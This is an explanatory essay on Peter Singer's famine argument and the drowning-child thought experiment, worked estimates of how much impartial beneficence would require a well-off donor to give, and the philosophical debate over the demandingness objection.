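# Demanding impartial ethics and the limits of moral motivation

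## What did Singer argue, and how does ordinary morality differ?

Moral theories differ in how much they require people to give up for strangers. Most people believe they must not harm anyone and owe a good deal to their own children and friends, but they see helping strangers in distant countries as generosity. Some philosophers instead defend impartial beneficence, which means helping others while giving equal weight to each person's good, however distant that person is. Their theories require well-off people to give up far more than most now do, and critics call these theories too demanding. Even people who accept a demanding theory seldom live up to it. Ingmar Persson, Julian Savulescu and others have proposed strengthening moral motivation itself, by biomedical means if these prove safe and effective.

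Much of the modern debate starts from the article *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1972). He argued that people in rich countries act wrongly when they spend money on things they do not need instead of giving it to famine relief.

### Famine in Bengal and the drowning child

Singer wrote the article in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made at least nine million people from East Bengal (now Bangladesh) destitute refugees. India could not feed them without taking money from its own development programme. By Singer's figures, keeping them alive for a year would cost £464 million, and donors had given about £65 million in total. Britain, one of the more generous donors, had given £14.75 million, but had already spent more than £275 million developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner. Singer chose Bengal because the press had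 covered it so fully that nobody could claim not to know about it, not because he thought it morally special. India soon went to war so that the refugees could go home, and he added a note that this did not affect the argument.

The philosopher David Edmonds tells the story of Singer's article in *Death in a Shallow Pond* (2025), which he calls "the biography of a famous thought experiment" in the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2026). According to Neri's hostile review, *Death in a Shallow Pond by David Edmonds*, the book traces Singer's thinking to the anti-war movements of the 1960s and sets it against the ossified academic philosophy of the time. The New Republic's interview with Edmonds, *What Happened to Effective Altruism?*, opens with Singer at Oxford in 1971, where he was one of the few vegetarians and staged demonstrations with papier-mâché chickens on Cornmarket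 Street. The article has something of the same activist spirit, and closes with the claim that philosophers who accept its conclusion ought to act on it.

The argument itself is short:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. Anyone who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to prevent it.
3. Well-off people can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving to relief organisations, and what they would give up, such as new clothes or a new car, is not of comparable importance.
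4. So well-off people ought to give, and they act wrongly if they do not.

Singer offered no defence of the first premise, and told readers who reject it to stop there. The third premise is a factual claim, and some of the objections he considered dispute it. One is that private giving allows governments to avoid their responsibility. Singer thought they were more likely to avoid it if citizens gave nothing, because they would conclude that their citizens do not care. Another objection is that famine relief only postpones starvation while populations keep growing. If that is true, he answered, it is a reason to fund population control rather than keep the money. In a later postscript he added that development aid, especially for agriculture, is usually a better long-term investment than food.

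The argument's main moral claim is therefore its second premise. Singer illustrated it with a case that is now far better known than the article. A man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning in it. He clearly ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though his clothes will get muddy. In Edmonds's retelling, the rescuer also ruins an expensive new pair of shoes. Singer argued that the principle behind this judgment applies equally when the people in need are far away and when millions of others could help just as well.

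### A strong principle and a moderate one

Singer gave a strong and a moderate version of the second premise. The strong version says people must prevent bad things unless doing so requires sacrificing something of *comparable* moral importance. The moderate version says they must prevent very bad things unless doing so requires sacrificing something *morally significant*, so a much smaller sacrifice can excuse them. The strong version seems to require giving until a further gift would cause the donor, or the donor's dependents, as much suffering as it relieves. The moderate version may let the donor stop sooner, because reducing a family to that level could count as a significant loss. Singer thought even the moderate version would require people to give up so many trivial purchases that the consumer society would slow down and perhaps disappear.

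Singer believed the strong version was correct. He offered the moderate version to show that even a principle he considered undeniable would change how people live.

The pond case supports at most the moderate version of Singer's principle. The duty to rescue the child seems clear because the rescuer loses almost nothing, so the case is evidence only about sacrifices that small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* points out that an argument for a duty to do as much good as possible would have to start from a case where the rescuer must lose both legs to save the child, or die to save two children. Most people do not find it obvious that anyone has to make such sacrifices. Singer supported the strong version on other grounds. He held that some element of impartiality is part of the idea of a moral judgement, so nobody may give extra weight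 to their own interests merely because they are their own. A reader can agree that the child must be rescued without accepting that claim about impartiality.

The moderate principle is weak in a different way, because it leaves open what counts as morally significant. The philosopher John Arthur raised this objection, and Singer conceded in the postscript that a person could regard being fashionably dressed as morally significant without being obviously irrational. Such a person would escape the duty. Singer replied that most people admit to spending considerable sums on things that do not matter morally even by their own standards, so the principle still applies to them. But he came to think the principle was too easy to evade.

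Neither of Singer's principles presupposes utilitarianism, though he was inclined towards it and readers often take his argument to be an application of it. Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome, impartially judged, and utilitarianism is the form of it that measures outcomes by the total well-being of everyone affected. For a utilitarian, spending an evening watching television is wrong if volunteering at a food bank would have done more good, and volunteering is wrong too if something else would have done more good still. Singer counted "doing something that is wrong in itself" as a sacrifice of comparable importance, so a reader who thinks theft is wrong in itself need not steal for famine relief, whereas a utilitarian doesn't regard any act as wrong in itself. Singer's argument would also require nothing in a world without serious evils to prevent,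 but some forms of utilitarianism would still require everybody to work full time to make happy people happier. Singer also drew support from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who held that whatever a person has in superabundance belongs by natural right to the poor.

The practical difference is currently small. Singer accepted that, given present conditions, the strong principle implies that people ought to work full time to relieve great suffering.

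### What ordinary morality leaves optional

Commonsense morality is the set of moral beliefs that most people hold, including the belief that they have limited duties to strangers and stronger duties to those close to them. According to *The Demandingness Objection* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, 2023), a chapter of a textbook sympathetic to utilitarianism, commonsense morality allows people to spend most of their income on themselves, their loved ones and their own projects, and treats charity as praiseworthy but optional. This view of money rests on several distinct beliefs.

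The first is that some acts are supererogatory, meaning good but not required. Giving to famine relief is the standard example. People thank the donor for being generous, and nobody condemns the neighbour who bought a car instead. Singer did not deny that supererogatory acts exist, but he thought people had drawn the line between required and optional acts in the wrong place. He suggested that making others as happy as possible might count as optional, for instance, while keeping them from starving would not. To explain where the line now runs, he drew on the philosopher J. O. Urmson's idea that the rules of duty prohibit conduct that would make life together in a society intolerable. A society cannot survive if its members kill and steal, but it can if they ignore starving foreigners. Singer thought this might explain the line but that it did not justify it.

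The idea of supererogatory acts rests on a prerogative, a permission to favour your own good even when another act would do more good overall. If a man must choose between his own life and the lives of two strangers, commonsense morality permits him to save himself and regards saving the strangers as heroic. Singer granted that, in normal circumstances, people do best if each looks first to their own life. But he regarded this as a rule of thumb for creatures of limited altruism, and thought that an evil as extreme as starvation overrides it.

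Special ties, by contrast, can require partiality as well as permit it. Suppose a mother can save either her own child or two strangers. Many people think she would be wrong to choose the strangers. Special ties also commit part of a person's time and money in advance, which limits what strangers can claim. A utilitarian can approve of parents putting their children first if this has the best results overall, but cannot accept that a child's good counts for more because the child is one's own.

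Finally, ordinary morality includes the act-omission doctrine, the view that doing harm is harder to justify than failing to benefit. On this view, someone who buys a new coat and lets a stranger starve has not done anything comparable to starving the stranger. The doctrine also limits the prerogative. If killing were no worse than letting die, a man who may let two people die to save himself might equally kill them to save himself, which not even consequentialism allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that anyone who wants the prerogative must also accept the prohibition on doing harm.

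Rejecting consequentialism is not enough to make morality less demanding. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher writing in 1930, rejected it because he recognised independent duties not to kill, lie or break promises, which may forbid an act even when it would have the best outcome. But he also held that a person must produce as much good as possible whenever none of those duties stands in the way. Ross would forbid killing one person to save two, but his view would also require someone to help at a food bank that is short of volunteers rather than spend the evening watching television. His theory is demanding because, like consequentialism, it includes an unlimited duty of beneficence. Commonsense morality is less demanding because it limits that duty, chiefly through the prerogative.

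### Is a donation like the pond?

Singer's case for changing commonsense morality depends on there being no morally important difference between wading into a pond to save a child and sending money abroad. Critics argue that several differences matter: the child in the pond is close by, the rescuer can see who it is, nobody else is there to help, and the case is an emergency. The philosophers Peter Unger, Shelly Kagan and Theron Pummer agree with Singer and deny that such differences, alone or together, weaken the duty to help.

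Singer conceded one reason to help a neighbour first, which is that people may know better what a neighbour needs and be better placed to provide it. But this reason concerns effectiveness, and he thought that by 1971 relief organisations with expert staff on the spot had largely removed it. Without it, anyone who accepts a principle of impartiality has no ground for preferring people nearby. Frances Kamm, the best-known defender of the opposite view, holds that distance can matter to the duty to rescue. Edmonds, in The New Republic, paraphrases Singer as regarding the preference for people nearby as an evolutionary hangover and a moral error. Its evolutionary origin alone doesn't show that it is an error, since parental love presumably has the same sort of origin and few people call it one. The argument has to rest on impartiality, and it will persuade only those who already accept that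 principle.

The victim's identity seems to matter less. Singer mentioned it only briefly, saying that it makes no difference whether the person in need is a neighbour's child or a Bengali "whose name I shall never know". We can test this with a case in which the victim is unidentified but everything else stays the same. Someone who hears a cry from a dark lake and has a lifebelt within reach must surely throw it, even with no idea who is out there.

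Other possible helpers raise a harder problem. Singer first replied that people at the pond are not excused from helping because others are also watching and doing nothing. He then took seriously a stronger form of the objection. If everyone in similar circumstances gave £5, the refugees would have enough; no one has a reason to give more than others similarly placed; so no one has to give more than £5. Singer pointed out that the first premise is hypothetical but the conclusion is not. It follows only that no one would have to give more than £5 if everyone gave £5, and not everyone does.

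This seems right, but it has an odd result. If each person should give to the limit because others give little, and everyone does so, the fund will overflow and part of the sacrifice will be wasted. Singer's solution was that what a person owes depends on what others have given or can be expected to give, so their mere ability to help does not affect the duty.

The strongest objection, made by Violetta Igneski and Fiona Woollard among others, is that the pond case involves a special duty of emergency rescue, distinct from and stronger than any general duty to do good. In a supporting example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman passes a drowning child on her way to make a donation that will save two lives and cannot wait. If rescue were just one way of doing good among others, she ought to walk on, because the donation would save more lives. Many people think she ought to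 stop. If they are right, the duty to rescue differs from the duty to donate, and a judgment about the pond does not automatically apply to donations.

A convinced consequentialist will say that she should walk on. For everyone else, the case seriously weakens the analogy, though perhaps less than it first appears. It shows which duty takes priority when the two conflict, but usually they do not conflict, and the alternative to donating is buying a new coat. A duty can be weaker than the duty to rescue a drowning child and still outweigh anybody's claim to a new coat. So the objection weakens the conclusion Singer can draw from the pond case, but it does not make famine relief purely optional.

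The pond rescue is also usually a single event, while a donor who saves one life finds another in equal danger the next day, and another after that. Andrew Kuper, Travis Timmerman and others have therefore asked what a rescuer must do when there are so many drowning children that saving them leaves no time for anything else. Many people think that the rescuer may stop at some point. This is a serious challenge to the strong principle, but it does not excuse someone who has not yet helped anyone.

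### Two different distances

In the review *Death in a Shallow Pond*, Kemple, a retired family doctor, reports Edmonds's view that the thought experiment requires more than almost all of us are prepared to do. This is true, and there are two separate reasons it can be. One is the difference in standards between what a demanding theory requires and what commonsense morality requires. The other is the motivation gap between what a moral view requires and what people are moved to do.

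A dentist might hold the ordinary view and live up to it. She keeps her promises, looks after her elderly father, harms nobody and gives a little to the local hospice. By her own moral standards, she has no motivation gap. She gives far less than Singer's principle requires, entirely because her standards differ from his. Another man sees the child in the pond and knows that he ought to wade in, but walks on because he is late for work. Singer and commonsense morality both require the rescue, so his failure comes from a lack of motivation.

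Plenty of people find Singer's argument convincing and go on living much as before. According to MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, nobody lives in perfect accordance with utilitarianism, including utilitarian philosophers. Singer expected this. He wrote that most people are self-interested to some degree, so very few will do everything they ought to do, but that it would hardly be honest to treat this as evidence that they have no such duty.

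The two distances call for different remedies. If commonsense morality is correct, the dentist already does what morality requires. If Singer is correct, she falls short, but making her more conscientious would not help because she already does everything her conscience tells her to. She would have to change her mind about what morality requires. The man at the pond only needs a stronger motive to do what he already believes he should.

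Urmson and the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick worried that a moral code too far beyond ordinary capacities would lead people to stop complying with it altogether. People told that they must refrain from murder and also give away everything they do not need might do neither. Singer thought such a general breakdown was a remote possibility, and one worth risking to end widespread starvation. He also thought the worry underestimated how much people are influenced by those around them. A proposal that everyone should give away half their income sounds absurd where a rich man who gives 5 per cent passes for very generous, but it might sound timid in a society that let nobody have more than enough while others went short. In any case, Singer argued, the worry applies only to what people should demand of one another, not to what each of them ought to do.

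## How much would impartial morality ask of one well-off person?

Singer's strong principle requires people to give until giving more would cause them as much suffering as it would relieve. That point depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value to a person as they get richer, and on how much good a gift does. For example, how much may a donor keep if she has no children and can spend $100,000 a year after tax, and the stranger she could help lives on $1,000 a year?

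### Where giving stops doing good

Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of spending. On this assumption, every doubling of spending adds the same amount of well-being, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. The value of an extra dollar is therefore inversely proportional to what a person already spends, so a dollar does a hundred times as much good for the stranger, who spends $1,000, as for the donor, who spends $100,000.

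As she gives, each dollar she has left matters more to her. Let D be what she still spends, R what the recipient spends, and m the number of times more good a charity does with a dollar than the recipient would get from the dollar in cash. Giving one more dollar has a cost to her (the well-being she loses) of 1/D, and it produces a benefit of m/R. The gift does more good than harm as long as m/R is greater than 1/D, which is the same as saying:

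D > R/m

If she gives plain cash, m is 1, so she should give away $99,000 and live on $1,000, as the recipients do. If she gives to a charity three times as good as cash, she should keep giving until she lives on $333, which would leave her poorer than the people she is helping.

A multiple of three is realistic. The charity GiveDirectly sends about $1,000 by mobile phone to households in poor parts of five African countries. GiveWell, an American organisation that researches how much good charities do per dollar, estimates in *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) that these transfers are 30 to 40 per cent as cost-effective as its own marginal grants, so those grants do 2.5 to 3.3 times as much good per dollar as cash. The right figure for the formula is probably higher, because only about half the value that GiveWell credits to the transfers is the recipients' own extra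 consumption. Most of the rest goes to people in nearby villages, where recipients spend some of the money. The recipients are also poorer than the stranger in the example. Those in Rwanda consume about $533 a head per year, in dollars adjusted for local prices. The donor will not run out of recipients, since the five countries have roughly 18.6 million households in extreme poverty.

The logarithm is an assumption, but replacing it changes the result little. If cash is the best gift available, the donor stops giving when she and the recipient have equal amounts, on any curve where money matters less the more a person has, provided they share the same curve. If the value of a dollar fell with the square of spending, a charity three times as good as cash would take the donor down to about $577 instead of $333. Under the logarithm, even a charity a tenth as good as cash would take her down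 to $10,000. The roughness of these estimates therefore doesn't justify keeping most of her income.

She would have to stop giving much sooner than that, because she needs to keep earning. Nobody can hold down a well-paid job on $333 a year. She needs a home within reach of work, presentable clothes, food and medical care. If these cost $30,000 a year, she can give $70,000. If she cut her spending to $333, she would give another $29,667 in the first year, but she would lose her job and with it the $70,000 she could have given in each later year. So a consequentialist will let her spend a dollar on herself whenever doing so adds more than a dollar to what she can give in the long run. Some rest and company probably qualify, since an exhausted and lonely donor may stop giving altogether.

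This allowance exists for the sake of the recipients. If she could do the same job on $25,000, she would have to give away the other $5,000 too, and if she could earn more in a job she dislikes, she might have to take it. The reasoning also extends beyond money. In his foreword to Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, first published in 2009, the television writer Michael Schur mentions people who gave a kidney to a stranger. They had read that the chance of dying from having only one kidney is 1 in 4,000, and concluded that keeping the second would mean valuing their own life 4,000 times more than somebody else's.

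### The same money in lives

Spending is a poor measure of what a dying child stands to lose, so it helps to redo the example in terms of lives saved. GiveWell (2021, last revised November 2025) estimates that, across its grants from 2022 to 2024, saving a life cost an average of about $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with malaria medicine, $4,500 with small payments to parents who have their babies vaccinated, and $5,500 with malaria nets.

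These figures are far higher than those in older charity appeals. GiveWell (2017) quotes Singer's complaint about a campaign that promised to save ten lives for $100, at $10 a net. A net now costs about $6, but most children who sleep under one would have survived without it, so by the newer estimate saving a life takes roughly 900 nets.

The donor spends $5,500 every twenty days. If she gives $10,000 a year, she saves two or three lives each year. If she gives $70,000 a year, she saves between 13 and 20 each year, and between 500 and 800 over a forty-year career.

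GiveWell describes its estimates as often highly uncertain. They depend on studies that may have tested unusually well-run programmes, guesses about how well the results carry over to other places, and judgements about such things as the value of extra income compared with preventing a death. They can also differ widely for the same programme. In March 2024 GiveWell made two grants to one malaria charity for the same work, and estimated that saving a life would cost $3,500 in the Nigerian state of Borno and $6,500 in Togo. Before it made its own estimates, GiveWell relied on a widely used international report, and in 2011 it found that errors had made one of the report's published figures wrong by a factor of about 100.

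The average cost of saving a life can also mislead a donor about what her own gift will do, because charities tend to fund the best opportunities first. In a hypothetical example from GiveWell, the first $1 million spent on nets goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives at $5,000 each, and the next $2 million saves 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000.

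All of this matters a great deal for choosing between charities, but less for deciding how much to give. Suppose the true price of saving a life is ten times the highest of the four averages, or $55,000. The donor could still save somebody every year and live on $45,000. On the logarithmic scale, her loss is only slightly larger than the loss from halving her spending, and anyone who gives her good and the stranger's equal weight will think a life is worth more than that.

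### When the cases keep coming

Perhaps the demands on her are so high because her own good and a stranger's count equally. Suppose instead that morality let her count her own good ten times as much as a stranger's, so that she had to help only when the benefit was more than ten times her own loss. If she gave cash, she could stop only when she was down to $10,000, and if she gave to the charity that is three times as good, $3,333. Even a prerogative this large would make no difference to her, because both figures are below the $30,000 she needs for her job. To let her stop after giving away 10 per cent, the rule would have to let her count her own good 90 times as much as a stranger's if she gave cash, and 270 times as much if she gave to the better charity.

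The rule is so strict because it applies to each gift separately. If $5,500 from the donor would give a child another sixty years of life, a tenth of that benefit is six years. Hardly anybody would give up six years of life to keep $5,500, so she must pay. The same comparison applies to the next child, however much she has already given. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, applying the same ratio to her whole life doesn't make the rule less strict. If each gift benefits others more than ten times as much as it harms her, then so do all her gifts together.

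The case for giving more money weakens as she gives, because each dollar matters more to her as she gets poorer. But the next year's salary puts her back at $100,000, where a dollar again does a hundred times more good for somebody else. A rule that capped her total sacrifice would have to count what she has already given up, and several philosophers have proposed such rules.

When other people refuse to give, she has to give more. Imagine that a thousand people in her position could meet a need of $10 million a year. If they all contribute, each gives $10,000. If 800 of them refuse, the remaining 200 must give $50,000 each, and if 900 refuse, the rest would have to give everything they have. The formula has no term for fairness between donors, so other people's gifts affect her only through R and m. When others give generously, R rises because recipients are less poor, and m falls because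 the cheapest ways of saving lives are already paid for. Her next dollar then does less good, so she can stop sooner. A person who lives among generous people therefore has to give less than an equally rich person who doesn't. Many find this unfair, and Liam Murphy has argued that nobody has to do more than a fair share.

### Dropping the limits of commonsense morality

These calculations assume that everyone's good counts equally, or nearly so, and most people don't believe that. In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) argue that people should move towards this view. They say commonsense morality developed in small societies whose members could affect only their immediate surroundings, and that it no longer suits people who can affect lives all over the world and for centuries to come. They would drop several of its limits, and they accept that the result demands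 a lot of the well off. They put no figures on these changes, but we can do so using the example. Suppose the donor starts as an ordinary decent person who gives away $1,000 a year and thinks of it as generosity.

Persson and Savulescu expect abandoning the act-omission doctrine to make an especially great practical difference. Commonsense morality forbids the donor to kill a stranger to save herself $5,500, or even $70,000. If failing to save is as hard to justify as killing, she may not let a stranger die to keep either sum. This duty to save is much harder to discharge than the duty not to kill. She can avoid killing anyone by staying at home, but however much she gives, there will be another person she could have saved.

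Persson and Savulescu trace the doctrine to a feeling that people are responsible for an event in proportion to how much they caused it. People feel even less responsible when many act together, as when many walkers each wear away a little of a lawn. Without the doctrine, the donor can't excuse herself by saying that millions of others are letting the same child die.

If people close by still came first, her new duty would mostly be to give to the poor of her own country. If they live on $20,000 a year, her first dollar does five times as much good for one of them as it does for her. She would owe them nothing under the ten-to-one prerogative, because five is less than ten. Once distant strangers count equally, her first dollar does a hundred times as much good as it does for her, so the prerogative no longer exempts her from giving it. If she had a child, the change would also affect her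 family, because the $30,000 for university fees could instead save five to eight other people's children.

**The exclusion of animals.** She is already giving everything above the $30,000 she needs for work, so no further change can require her to give more while that figure holds. But Persson and Savulescu extend altruism to all sentient beings, so animals also have a claim on the $70,000 she gives. If some animal charity prevents more suffering per dollar than malaria nets do, the money should go there first. She also has new duties in how she spends the $30,000, especially on food, because a meal that gives her a little pleasure may have caused an animal a great deal of pain.

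**The discounting of future people.** People feel relieved when a painful operation is put off for a day, even if the delay makes it hardly any less likely to happen. Persson and Savulescu think this bias towards the near future is arguably irrational, and that altruism should extend to future generations. If so, the donor could never finish meeting her duties. Even if poverty ended and she owed nothing more to today's poor, people not yet born would still need a habitable planet. She would also have to live in a way that leaves them as many resources as people have now, even though her own effect on the climate is tiny.

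They would also revise the idea of justice so that it requires a more equal distribution of welfare. While the donor is much better off than the recipients, this gives her a reason to give. A utilitarian would have her keep giving to a very effective charity until she was down to $333, but someone who cares about equality for its own sake has a reason to let her stop at $1,000, when she is as poor as the recipients.

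So the first two changes account for nearly all the money. A reader who accepts only those two, because they think animals matter less or that nobody can predict what future people will need, has still accepted that the donor should give away about $70,000 a year.

### What people give

According to *Donor Insights*, a survey report by the Charities Aid Foundation, six in ten people worldwide gave money to somebody in need, a charity or a religious cause in 2025, and on average people gave 1 per cent of their income. Africans gave the largest share, 1.6 per cent, and Europeans the smallest, 0.6 per cent. Uchida (2026) reports in *Key takeaways from Giving USA on 2025 philanthropy trends* that Americans give about 1.7 per cent of their disposable income, down from peaks of 2.4 per cent in 2000 and 2005.

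Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) estimates that of the $617.2 billion American individuals, foundations, companies and estates gave that year, about $33 billion, or 5 per cent, went to international affairs. If the donor gave the average American share and divided it among causes as the country does, she would send about $90 a year abroad. Even if all of that went to the best charities, she would need forty to sixty years to save one life.

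A small minority gives much more. Giving What We Can's *A powerful community of effective givers* lists 11,028 people, including Singer, who have pledged at least 10 per cent of their income for life. According to its *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026), the organisation gained about 1,100 of these pledges in a year and hoped for roughly 1,500 in 2026.

Singer publicly recommends giving far less than his principle demands. In the preface to *The Life You Can Save*, he separates the goal of presenting a very demanding standard, which he says some might call impossible, from the goal of getting readers to give more. For the second goal, he offers suggestions that he thinks will leave most people happier. The organisation he founded under the same name sets its recommended rates by bracket, like an income tax. A blog post, *Donation amount*, lists them: nothing on the first $40,000 of income,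 1 per cent on income between $40,000 and $81,000, 5 per cent up to $140,000, 10 per cent up to $320,000, and so on to 50 per cent of anything above $53 million.

On an income of $100,000 this comes to $1,360, less than the average American gives. The brackets apply to income before tax, so a donor who has $100,000 left after tax would give more, perhaps $3,360 on a salary of $140,000. Both amounts are deliberately a tiny fraction of what the strong principle requires. The Life You Can Save's *Take the Pledge* describes the recommended amounts as having "a barely noticeable impact on your standard of living".

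| What the donor follows | Gives per year | Lives saved per year, at $3,500 to $5,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| World average (CAF) | $1,000 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Singer's public scale, on $100,000 before tax | $1,360 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| American average (Uchida) | $1,700 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 10 per cent pledge | $10,000 | 2 to 3 |
| Impartial beneficence, keeping her job | $70,000 | 13 to 20 |
| Impartial beneficence, down to the recipient's level | $99,000 | 18 to 28 |

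Governments have meanwhile been giving less. Official aid from the main donor countries fell from $215.1 billion in 2024 to $174.3 billion in 2025, according to preliminary figures from the OECD (2026). This was a drop of 23.1 per cent in real terms, the largest on record. American aid fell by 56.9 per cent and humanitarian aid from all donors by 35.8 per cent. The OECD projected that total aid would fall another 5.8 per cent in 2026. Not all of the lost money would have reached the very poor, since official aid also includes support for Ukraine and the cost of housing refugees in donor countries. But core development programmes lost more than a quarter of their direct funding.

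Like any other refusal to give, the aid cuts leave people poorer and reopen to the donor cheap ways of saving lives that governments used to pay for. GiveWell's averages cover grants approved up to January 2025, so they hardly reflect this. Bill Gates told the New York Times in May 2025 that his foundation normally saved lives for $2,000 or $3,000 each and was now doing it for less. The forum post *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?* quotes his remark, though its author could only guess that the aid cuts explained the lower cost. This is one funder's rough figure, but one would expect the cuts to lower the cost.

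Private donors have replaced very little of the lost aid. GiveWell (2025) made nearly $50 million in grants in direct response to the cuts, about 1/800 of the fall in official aid. Replacing the full loss would take about four million people each giving $10,000 a year.

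## Does asking so much count against a moral theory?

Many philosophers reject any theory that produces a figure like $70,000 a year. They think that if a theory implies that a well-off woman acts wrongly unless she gives away most of what she earns, the theory is mistaken, however reasonable its premises look. Critics usually direct this demandingness objection at consequentialism, but it applies just as well to Singer's strong principle.

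### The argument

Seven Pillars Institute's *Demandingness Objection* gives the argument in a form due to the philosopher Tim Mulgan. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. Consequentialism requires people to make a certain sacrifice, D.
2. It is unreasonable for a moral theory to require D.
3. So consequentialism makes unreasonable demands.

Tanyi (2015), in *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory*, turns this into an objection by adding that we have reason to reject a theory that makes demands of that kind.

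D can be any sacrifice that the critic finds excessive, even a small one. Mulgan (1994), in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, imagines a woman called Affluent who already gives a good deal to charity. She has two pamphlets, one from an aid organisation and one from a music teacher, and can afford to pay only one. She loves her children, so she buys them music lessons, although she knows the charity would do far more good with the money. A consequentialist has to say that she acts wrongly, and the critic replies that this is unreasonable.

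Some consequentialists reject the first premise. In *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, Sobel lists thirteen replies to the objection, most of which try to show that consequentialism requires less than it seems to. One is that people who neglect their friends burn out. But the $70,000 figure already allows for that, and Mulgan thinks it fairly obvious that the best aid agencies do more good with our money than we could do by spending it among ourselves. So whether the argument succeeds depends on the second premise.

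Critics have supported that premise in different ways. Some rely on the intuition that sacrifices like these are supererogatory. Others, following the British philosopher Bernard Williams, point to what such demands would do to a person's life. Still others say that people cannot bring themselves to comply, and that nobody has a duty to do what they can't.

### Is the intuition enough?

Sobel shows the force of the intuition with the story of Harriet Tubman. After escaping from slavery, she went back to Maryland between 13 and 19 times and led between 70 and 300 people to freedom. She suffered from seizures, slaveholders had posted rewards for her capture, and she travelled in winter because fewer people were about. She died almost penniless in a home for the poor that she had founded. Yet she concentrated on places where she had family, and might have rescued a few more people by going where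 they were easier to reach. A consequentialist who thinks that any act short of the best is wrong must say that those choices were wrong, which nearly everybody will find outrageous.

Tubman's case counts strongly against a theory that requires nothing less than the best. It gives much less support to the view critics usually want to defend, that ordinary lives are morally acceptable. If a theory required half of what Tubman did, she would meet its standard, but almost everybody else would still fail it.

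Consequentialists can also separate wrongness from blame. Blaming someone is itself an act with consequences, and blaming Tubman would only discourage people, so a consequentialist ought to praise her. Derek Parfit argued that some wrong acts deserve no blame. In his example, Clare gives her child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. She acts wrongly, but from a love that it is best, on the whole, for parents to have. Mulgan concludes that this argument wouldn't excuse Affluent. She has known for some time that she would face such choices, and things would have gone better if she had made herself more impartial, so she can't claim to have the best motives. In any case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, critics want more than an excuse. They think Affluent is free to buy the lessons, and calling her act "wrong but blameless" denies that.

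In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), Kagan complains that almost everyone accepts the objection uncritically. He says that feeling free to do less than the best does not justify doing less, and that to stop at that feeling is "mere intuition mongering". He asks what reason there is to limit the duty to do good.

Kagan assumes that his opponents bear the burden of proof, but they may not. Many consequentialists take it as obvious that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome. Hurley, in *Why Consequentialism’s “Compelling Idea” Is Not*, argues that this idea isn't intuitive. If he is right, critics of consequentialism bear no greater burden of proof than its defenders do.

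Tedesco (2011), in *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism*, traces the disagreement to a difference in method. Most moral philosophers adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit, a procedure called reflective equilibrium. Kagan also bans "dangling distinctions", which we draw in particular cases but cannot support with any further reason. Brad Hooker, who accepts the demandingness objection, thinks some convictions are credible in themselves and that explanations have to stop somewhere. Each method supports its user's view of the objection, so either philosopher would beg the question if he simply appealed to his method.

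Tedesco tries to break the tie with brain science. Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered saving five people from a runaway trolley, either by diverting it onto a track where it would kill one man or by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Thinking about pushing the man engaged brain areas involved in emotion, and Greene took this to explain why people object to pushing him but not to diverting the trolley. Tedesco infers that our intuitions may be little more than products of evolution and culture, so we should not rely on them without further support.

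The scans are weak evidence about demandingness because they compared responses to two ways of killing a man, not decisions about how much to give to charity. The suspicion also covers more judgments than Tedesco needs it to. The judgment that a passer-by must wade into the pond is as quick and emotional as any, so if evolution discredits such judgments, it discredits Singer's best example as well as his critics' intuitions.

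A more worrying suspicion is that these particular intuitions come from self-interest, since the people who feel sure that the rich needn't give much are mostly people who would have to pay. Catherine Wilson has suggested that philosophers who argue for limits may be trying to justify keeping their privileged position, and Braddock (2013) argues that the causes of demandingness intuitions make them unreliable. Self-interest probably explains some of the resistance to Singer, but it can't easily explain why we think Tubman was entitled to a rest.

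Tanyi points out that the objection also assumes that most people share the intuition. He and Martin Bruder have run survey experiments on whether they do. A survey can show how common an intuition is, which matters to critics who claim to speak for common sense, but Kagan would ask for a reason even if everyone shared it.

An example in *Care and demandingness* shows why it looks odd to infer that a moral theory is false because it demands a lot. Suppose people on a long drive suspect that they took a wrong turn three hours ago. If they did, they will have to drive all the way back, but none of them would treat this as evidence that they took the right turn. The comparison works well if morality is about caring for people, because how much someone must sacrifice to help a child has no bearing on how much the child matters. It works less well if obligations are rules that members of a society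 impose on each other and enforce with blame. Such rules are more like taxes, which are bad if they are so high that hardly anyone will pay them.

Sobel distinguishes a modest version of the objection from an ambitious one. In the modest version, the intuition about Affluent is some evidence that consequentialism is mistaken, but the mistake may lie anywhere, perhaps in its neglect of rights. In the ambitious version, the mistake is the size of the demand. The replies so far do not refute the modest version. People who are confident that Affluent is morally permitted to buy the lessons have some reason to doubt consequentialism, though less than they may think if they are well off themselves.

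### What would such demands do to a person's life?

Williams tried to identify the mistake. In 1973 he gave the example of George, a chemist who strongly objects to chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job. If he refuses, the laboratory will hire a more enthusiastic chemist, so George would slow the work by accepting. A utilitarian concludes that he should accept.

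Williams called it "absurd" to demand this of a man like George, whose convictions are what his life is about. Utilitarianism treats those convictions as one source of satisfaction among millions, to be given up whenever other people's projects outweigh them. Williams thought this alienated a person from his own actions, and described it as an attack on his integrity "in the most literal sense", meaning that it breaks up the unity of his life.

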